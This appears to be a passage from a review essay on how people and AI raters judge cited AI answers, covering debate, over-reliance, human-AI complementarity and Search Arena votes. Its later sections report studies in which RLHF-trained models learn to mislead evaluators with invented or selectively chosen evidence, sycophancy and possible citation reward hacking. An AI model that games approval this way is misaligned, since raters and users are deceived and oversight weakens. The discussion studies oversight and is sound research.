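A simple calculation shows how much cherry-picking can mislead a rater, even when the source is reliable and the quote accurate. Suppose that 20 teams test a remedy. If the remedy does nothing, each trial has a 5% chance of reporting a benefit by accident, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the remedy works, suppose each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, so that at least one almost certainly will. What a favourable trial is worth as evidence depends on how the model found it:

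| How the model chose the trial | Chance of a favourable quote if the remedy works | Chance if it does nothing | Confidence that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one trial at random | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Searched all 20 for a favourable one | Nearly 100% | 64% | 61% |

The rater sees the same quote in both cases and cannot tell which row applies. Best-of-n makes the second row more likely.

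Menick and colleagues treat contested claims as a special case of cherry-picking. A model can quote one side of a dispute as though the matter were settled, or present a majority opinion as a fact. WebGPT showed a mild form of this when OpenAI asked it 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on any other named culture. Each answer might be well supported, but a rater who saw only one could not detect the pattern.

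Some true claims have no short quote to support them. One example from Menick and colleagues is that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The evidence is a list of every president's occupations, and probably no one has written a sentence ruling out this one. Another is that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", which someone would have to establish by counting. Other claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument to connect them. GopherCite's raters had to reject such answers, and training on those ratings would teach a model to prefer claims that someone has already put into a sentence.

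### Debate as a reply

Both teams suggest debate as a remedy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If one model quotes the favourable trial of a treatment, its opponent can quote the trials in which the treatment failed.

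Debate could also help with negative claims. The judge could accept that no president was an AI researcher if an opponent with a strong incentive to find a counterexample fails to produce one. Menick and colleagues think that statistical claims would need a stronger procedure, and that contested claims raise social questions that a second model cannot settle. Debate would not help with the lighthouse either, because the keeper's logbook is not online, so the opponent could not quote it.

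Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, using AI debaters that could cite sources. The claims came from a dataset whose creators had checked them against scientific articles. The researchers recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, discussed it with AI over three rounds and then answered again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in others a single copy argued one side, which was wrong half the time.

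| Format | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser could be very persuasive when it was wrong. In 140 sessions, it argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and only 49.3% of those judgements were still right afterwards. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

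However, Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two formats at random. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at weighing arguments, which could explain some of the ten-point difference in final accuracy.

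The sources in this experiment also differed from WebGPT's and GopherCite's. The researchers had GPT-4o expand short search-result extracts, so the debaters were not quoting pages word for word, and the judges could not open the sources to check. The false side drew on sources of misinformation, which some judges may have recognised as unreliable. Debate might help less when both sides can quote a respectable publisher.

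In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about subjects such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Each person took part in only one format, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance, since each group had roughly 100 people or fewer.

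Debate was less dependable with AI models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no sources to cite, so their human result supports debate in general but not debate over citations. If a developer added an opponent to WebGPT or GopherCite, raters would read the original passages behind both sides' claims, which judges could not do in either experiment.

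## Experiments on people judging claims they cannot easily check

Besides testing debate, researchers have compared how people judge claims when shown passages from a source, a model's verdict with its reasons, or both. These experiments also measure over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a pool of 200. The pool came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

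The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that software had retrieved, about 1,900 words in all. The third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had generated from the same paragraphs, with a verdict and reasons. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The fourth group saw two explanations, one for the claim being true and one for it being false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, with citations linking the two.

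The table shows how often each group judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation had the right verdict.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, and the single explanation raised it to 74%. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, which suggests that they had not noticed anything wrong. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

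The fifth group's task was the closest to that of WebGPT's raters, who read an answer alongside cited extracts. Si and colleagues' figures imply that ChatGPT was wrong about 44 of the 200 claims, and that for about 32 of those, the paragraphs on screen contained all the evidence needed to settle the claim. Yet the fifth group judged only 43% of such claims correctly, which was not significantly better than the 35% for people who saw the explanation alone. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, but they had to find two relevant sentences among 1,900 words, beside an explanation that pointed to the wrong conclusion.

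Showing people explanations for both sides significantly reduced over-reliance, but they then made more mistakes on the claims that the single explanation got right. Participants mostly chose whichever side seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could make a false claim sound well founded. For example, one false claim ranked Joe Torre third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The explanation in favour repeated this and credited it to Wikipedia, while the one against correctly put Torre fifth. Without the Wikipedia page, a reader who did not follow baseball could only guess which ranking ChatGPT had made up.

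When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could notice this contradiction without knowing who Hughes was.

### Answers with links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how contradictions and links to sources affected 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The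 answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable links, or with both, and each person saw every combination.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

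An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of the links' benefit when Theta was wrong. Links or an explanation also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. For responses with an explanation but no links, the average was 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Training a reward model on those ratings could teach it what people find a satisfying explanation, but would not help it tell right answers from wrong ones. For responses that also had links, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so those ratings did carry some information about whether the answer was right.

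The links might have helped more if people had opened them more often. Participants opened at least one link on only 26% of the occasions when they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. In an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, participants opened links on 64% of occasions. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may just have been more careful. Even so, most of their answers were wrong, although the links were real and mostly accurate. GopherCite's raters, by contrast, could see the quotation without opening a link.

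Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million, roughly half the continent's 430 million or so. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

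### Errors in a confident tone

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers asked to look for factual errors missed more of them when answers were worded assertively, even though they had been told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers marked a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
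|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two answers. They were also marking answers in their own experiment, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Still, crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, a gap too large for two or three answers to explain.

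Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language, while the researchers marked errors in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively.

The crowdworkers probably did little research. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In an earlier part of the study, they also marked more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A general impression that an answer was bad seems to have influenced their judgement of its facts. The crowdworkers in that part agreed reasonably well on factual errors, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, but they may have been overlooking the same errors.

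### Sharing the work with an AI rater

If people miss errors, a developer could let an AI rater handle some claims and help people with the rest. Google DeepMind tested both ideas in *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

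The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search engine. It split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against each one, selected word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI rater matched the gold label on 87.7% of the sentences. In a first round, 475 crowdworkers who could search the web but had no AI help matched it on 75.1%. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people handled only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues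 chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

In a second round, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate set of about 72 crowdworkers for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for the three most informative groups.

| Help shown | All 280 | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
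| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in that row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.) Quotes helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but it made their judgements much worse when the AI was wrong, despite repeated warnings that the help could be misleading. Over-reliance did not fall when the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay for scoring at least 80%.

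Showing raters search results without the selected quotes made almost no difference to their accuracy, which was 68.7%. A form of debate in which raters saw two full AI reports, one for each verdict, also made almost no difference. Accuracy there was 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much to read that raters ignored the reports. The debates described earlier, which did raise accuracy, had several rounds.

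The overall benefit of quotes is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons. If none of the nine kinds of help worked, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be roughly one in five. Overall accuracy with quotes also did not differ significantly from accuracy with most of the other kinds of help. In a follow-up, 264 people with quotes scored 75.1%, and using their majority votes for the difficult sentences raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But the follow-up had no unassisted group for comparison, and some of the people in it had taken part before.

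Practice improved accuracy as much as help did. In a third round, with the same pool of crowdworkers, unassisted people scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, slightly more than people with quotes had scored in the second round. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full AI output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters judged about 13 sentences an hour in the third round, compared with 25 in the first. Reading AI output would have slowed three of the four groups, but raters may also have improved partly because they took more care, not because they became more skilled.

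### Tests with newer models

Two studies from 2026 found smaller benefits from dividing the work between people and AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people and paired them with GPT-5-mini. The questions covered general knowledge, logic, long documents and deception as well as facts. Sending questions to people when the model was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. On average, the combined systems were 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person or the model alone. DeepMind's gain therefore seems to depend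 on an AI rater whose confidence predicts its mistakes well.

Both studies also tested a less direct form of advice, in which the model offers several possible answers with reasons and the person chooses. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The rise was 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point rise could easily be due to chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

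Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing raters three answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, without confidence scores. The study used 416 raters and 3,957 questions, and took the most common answer among three people as the final judgement. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second kind of help, Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong then fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

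The three-answer format did worst on the 300 questions from FACTS, a test of factual accuracy, where people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with it. The version of Sonnet that wrote the suggestions could not search the web, so many may have been poor. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing groups this way does not prove the help caused the changes. The results do suggest that offering a choice of answers is not enough to make people think independently, since a wrong list can distract them as much as a wrong verdict.

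### Is evidence better than a verdict?

In all three experiments that separated evidence from explanations, people shown passages, links or quotes did better when the model was wrong than people shown an explanation of its verdict. They were right 54% of the time against 35% in the study by Si and colleagues, 32% against 17% in the one by Kim and colleagues, and 64% against about 45% in the one at DeepMind. When the model was right, people shown the explanation did better, by between 5 and 8 percentage points.

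Which format gives higher accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. If an explanation adds g points when the model is right and costs c points when it is wrong, it comes out ahead when

share of right verdicts > c / (g + c)

The formula gives a threshold of about 70% for the first experiment, 75% for the second and 74% for the third. A good AI rater with a search engine may well exceed these thresholds on ordinary claims. DeepMind's rater was right 87.7% of the time and fell below the threshold only on the difficult sentences that it passed to people.

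There is less need for a person when the model is that accurate. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. People who read its explanations would be right about 82% of the time and people who read passages about 77%, so a developer who only wanted accurate labels would do better to use the model's verdicts directly. The main reason to add a person is to catch the model's errors, and people who read passages would catch more of them. People might behave differently if they knew how reliable the model was, but it is hard to see why that would make them more suspicious of it.

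WebGPT and GopherCite gave raters both an answer and evidence for it. In these experiments, showing people both protected them less well against a wrong answer than showing them evidence alone. The comparison isn't exact, because participants had to decide whether a claim was true, whereas the raters mainly had to decide whether a source supported it. GopherCite's raters also had much less to read than ten paragraphs, and they rejected nearly all the answers that DeepMind had paired with random quotes. However, people at TREC who saw GPT-4o's support label before choosing their own agreed with it more often, so suggestion can probably influence judgements of support too. A developer could ask raters to answer the question from the passages before showing them the model's answer. Shi and colleagues propose testing something similar, having people commit to a judgement before they see any advice.

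The evidence in these experiments was also fairer than the evidence a model trained to persuade raters might choose. Software retrieved the Wikipedia passages regardless of which side they would help, and the links were mostly accurate. DeepMind's AI rater searched for evidence on both sides, and people could run their own searches. None of the three experiments tested quotes that a model had picked to make a false answer look well supported, as in the example of the single favourable trial.

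### From single claims to long answers

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers judging one short claim or question at a time, while WebGPT's raters were regular contractors comparing two answers of a paragraph or more. DeepMind's test is the closest match to WebGPT's task because it used real chatbot answers. But people judged only one sentence from each answer, because reliable gold labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers.

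In DeepMind's first round, people judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking two ten-sentence answers in the same way would take about 48 minutes. WebGPT's raters, who did not have to research each claim, spent about 10 minutes comparing two answers, which means few of them could have checked every claim for truth.

Errors also accumulate over a long answer. Even the practised crowdworkers in DeepMind's third round judged only 82.7% of all sentences correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would judge all ten sentences of an answer correctly 15% of the time (0.827¹⁰). A rater can still prefer the better of two answers without being right about every sentence, but could easily miss a single false detail, as OpenAI found when WebGPT's raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

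Even experts may struggle to judge claims they cannot easily check. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a test in which PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports. The specialists worked on questions they had proposed in their own fields and received full pay only if they passed hidden tests. They were right about only 60.8% of the claims with known labels. The researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the specialists would probably have done better on the reports as a whole.

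Crowdworkers' scores on short claims are a poor estimate of how accurately trained raters judge long answers, and could be too high or too low. Practice and more time per claim should make trained raters more accurate, while longer answers and specialist subjects should make them less accurate. The share of false claims also differs. Si and colleagues made half of their claims false, and Kim and colleagues made half of Theta's answers wrong. A rater who mostly sees true statements has less reason to be suspicious and may miss an even larger share of the false ones.

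## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The experiments in the previous section took the model's answers as given and measured how people judged them. In RLHF, the answers also change in response to the judgements. If raters accept some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others, training can push the model towards those kinds.

### Why approval can rise without accuracy

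Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. They approve of

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 41% = 65.5%

of its answers. Now suppose training changes how the model argues, and raters come to accept 65% of the wrong answers. Approval rises to 77.5%, although the model is still right only half the time. To earn the same approval through accuracy alone, it would have to get nearly 75% of the questions right.

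More generally,

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of right answers that raters accept, and f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds a − f points of approval, which is 0.49 in the example before training. Once raters accept 65% of the wrong answers, it adds only 0.25. The more convincing the wrong answers become, the less approval the model gains by replacing them with right ones. Meanwhile, an extra point on the false positive rate adds half a point of approval throughout. Which of the two training improves depends largely on which is easier, and where the model has no means of finding the right answer, only persuasion is left.

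Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result of this kind. Training against a learned reward makes a trait more common if, among the answers the model already writes, those with the trait tend to score higher. (Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.) In the simplest case, every answer with the trait scores d points more than every answer without it. If a share p of the model's answers has the trait before training, the share afterwards is

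p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

where β is larger the less the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

If raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one 60% of the time, the false answer scores about 0.41 points higher, as calculated earlier. If the model initially writes each kind half the time, training with β = 1 raises the share of confident false answers to 60%, and β = 3 raises it to 77%. Best-of-64 would show a false answer almost every time, since at least one of the 64 drafts would almost certainly be false and every false draft scores higher than every true one. In practice, the scores of true and false answers overlap much more than this, so the effect would be weaker.

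Shapira and colleagues applied their result to sycophancy and found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments. Their proof covers any trait, including a persuasive tone, but it can't show how strongly real raters favour that trait, or whether an answer that scores highly on the reward model will also convince a person.

### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. For each question they kept two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 2 had to pick an option and argue for it. The answers counted as correct came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

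The researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using two reward models in separate runs. One was specific to the task and predicted the verdicts people gave, in an earlier study of debate, on arguments about the same kind of question. The other was general and was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

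Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They saw the passage, the question, both answer options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so evaluators had to search it for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

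The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column is a programming task.

| | Task-specific reward | General reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
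| Change in accuracy of the answers | Very small | Very small | Very small |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model making mistakes on different questions. The rise also wasn't caused by a few gullible evaluators, since 71% made more errors after the model was trained with the task-specific reward and 76% did after it was trained with the general one. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases.

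After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. This was partly because the scoring treated unsure evaluators as rejecting the answer, so they were counted as wrong whenever the answer was correct.

Approval also rose only half as much as in the example at the start of this section. If the model's accuracy stayed near 50%, the changes in approval and errors imply that evaluators became roughly 22 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer and 10 points less likely to accept a right one. With the general reward, their acceptance of right answers hardly changed.

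Both the original and the trained model invented evidence. The original model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and backed wrong answers with selected or invented evidence that seemed to fit. Training had apparently removed some of the contradictions that help people reject a wrong explanation. Software like GopherCite's would have blocked the invented quotations, but not real ones that misrepresented the passage.

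As a check, the researchers also trained the model with a reward for picking the correct option. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the learned rewards. This suggests that the problem came from what the rewards measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate how people check code. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and passed the students' tests more often.

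### Bugs in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran its code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. A model that does this will be right about half the time however well it argues. They looked through the code and found three problems:

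- **The reward models could not see the passage.** During reinforcement learning, both received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the passage.
- **The language model saw only the beginning of the passage.** The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, it judged that it was not in roughly 86–88% of cases.
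- **The programming task had length limits too.** The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

The first two problems greatly affect the approval calculation. A reward model that isn't given the passage has little basis for scoring right answers above wrong ones, so a and f are nearly equal and the language model earns almost no extra reward for being right. On most questions, the language model also lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, so arguing more persuasively was almost the only way left to earn a higher reward.

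Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three experiments, the question-answering task with the general reward. They first reproduced the original training, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave the language model and the reward model the full passages, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that can read much longer texts. They also had Llama 3.1 reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had ended at about 50%.

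A further run makes the cause less clear. The critics reintroduced the missing text problems but kept the new language model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The full passages clearly let the model learn the task. But the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove the harmful pattern without them, so the critics go too far when they attribute it entirely to the missing text. Their test is also too narrow to count rising reward with flat accuracy as harmful, although approval rises that way in the example.

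The rerun did not include human evaluators either, so the model could still have become more convincing when wrong, even though it was right 72% of the time. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that people accepted would fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%, so users would be misled slightly less often. But evaluators would catch only 30% of the model's errors, down from 53%, which would be a problem for a developer who relies on them to find the remaining errors.

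### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted in December 2025. They said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs might still have this problem. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long article.

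That difficulty is real, but withholding the passage from the reward model was a harsh way to imitate it. The evaluators in the experiment could at least search the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either, but had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

The critics also object that the paper presented its method as standard without mentioning these limits. A table in an appendix omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could not have worked out what each model received. The experiment is better described as a test of what happens when the reward model has almost no information about which answers are correct than as a test of RLHF in general.

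Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They are unsure how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of recruited raters.

### What remains for models that cite

The bugs affected the model's training, but not the evaluators' judgements of what it wrote. People who had the passage accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The experiment still shows that training on a reward with almost no information about which answers were correct can produce arguments that mislead real people, even though those people gave no feedback during training. It is unknown how much of this effect would remain with a sounder reward.

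The critique casts less doubt on the programming result, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the programs. The critics did not rerun this task, and in the December 2025 version they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and models' use of misleading language. On a test of political neutrality, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each increased by about 4%. Quoting a real source selectively is similar to paltering.

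Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics trained a model to cite web sources. The reward models for WebGPT and GopherCite received more information than those in the disputed experiment, because they were given the quotations along with the answer. But they did not receive what the model had left out and could not check whether the source was right, so OpenAI warned that training could still favour references that merely look convincing.

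There is some evidence about citations at different stages of training, though it comes from existing models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to three series of open models, each saved at four stages. On questions about real but little-cited work, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference rose from 4.8% before any instruction training to 56.7% in the finished models.

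Part of that rise comes from the models citing more often. Between 5% and 21% of their answers contained a citation before instruction training, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished models. Most of the increase in invented references had also appeared by the end of the imitation stage, before the models learned from preference comparisons. The odds of an invented reference were about 10 times their starting level at that point, and about 17 times after preference training. Human approval therefore can't be the main cause, unless it had already shaped the examples that the models imitated.

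But a careless rater could easily reward the habit. Naboulsi built a simple scoring model that considered only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed. It scored the finished model's answer higher than the earliest version's in 86% of pairs, largely because the finished model cited more. In instruction-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented reference from 34% to 74%, though the models may simply have been following the request. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, which means scoring well on a flawed measure at the expense of its real purpose, is possible but unproven here, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

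## What votes and audits of AI search products show

Developers can also collect comparisons from people who use AI search products. These people ask their own questions, follow no instructions and can ignore the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first large public collection of their votes. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with search-equipped models on a public website and cast 12,652 votes.

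A visitor to Search Arena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and can vote for the better one or declare a tie. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a fact. The rest asked for things like summaries, recommendations, analysis or creative writing, so many had no single right answer. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experts had to infer what the user wanted, so some of the disagreement is not evidence about the quality of the votes.

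### How the votes became coefficients

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula with one overall score, M, for each model, and added terms for features of the answers, such as length:

P(voter prefers A to B) = sigmoid(M(A) − M(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. One extra unit of z multiplies by e^γ the odds that A wins.

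The unit is a normalised relative difference in citations, not a single citation. The method comes from *Does style matter?* (2024) by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, the site that hosted Search Arena. It divides the difference between the two answers' citation counts by their total, (A − B) / (A + B), so six citations against four counts the same as twelve against eight, and then normalises the result. If that means the usual rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, a unit is one standard deviation of these relative differences.

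To test whether it mattered that citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and labelled the citations automatically:

1. Software downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents. The researchers dropped samples whose pages it could not retrieve.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the address cited for it.
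3. The same model compared each claim with the page and chose "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict".
4. The researchers counted each label in each answer and added the three counts to the regression.

### What voters favoured

The table converts the coefficients into odds. The last column gives the chance that an answer one unit higher on that feature beats an otherwise equal one.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds of winning multiplied by | Chance of winning |
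|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – | – |

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The coefficients support only the weaker claim that answers with relatively more irrelevant citations also won more often. Because the scale is relative, one irrelevant citation against none is the largest possible difference, while eleven supporting citations against ten is a tiny one. Nearly equal coefficients therefore don't mean that voters valued one irrelevant citation as much as one supporting citation.

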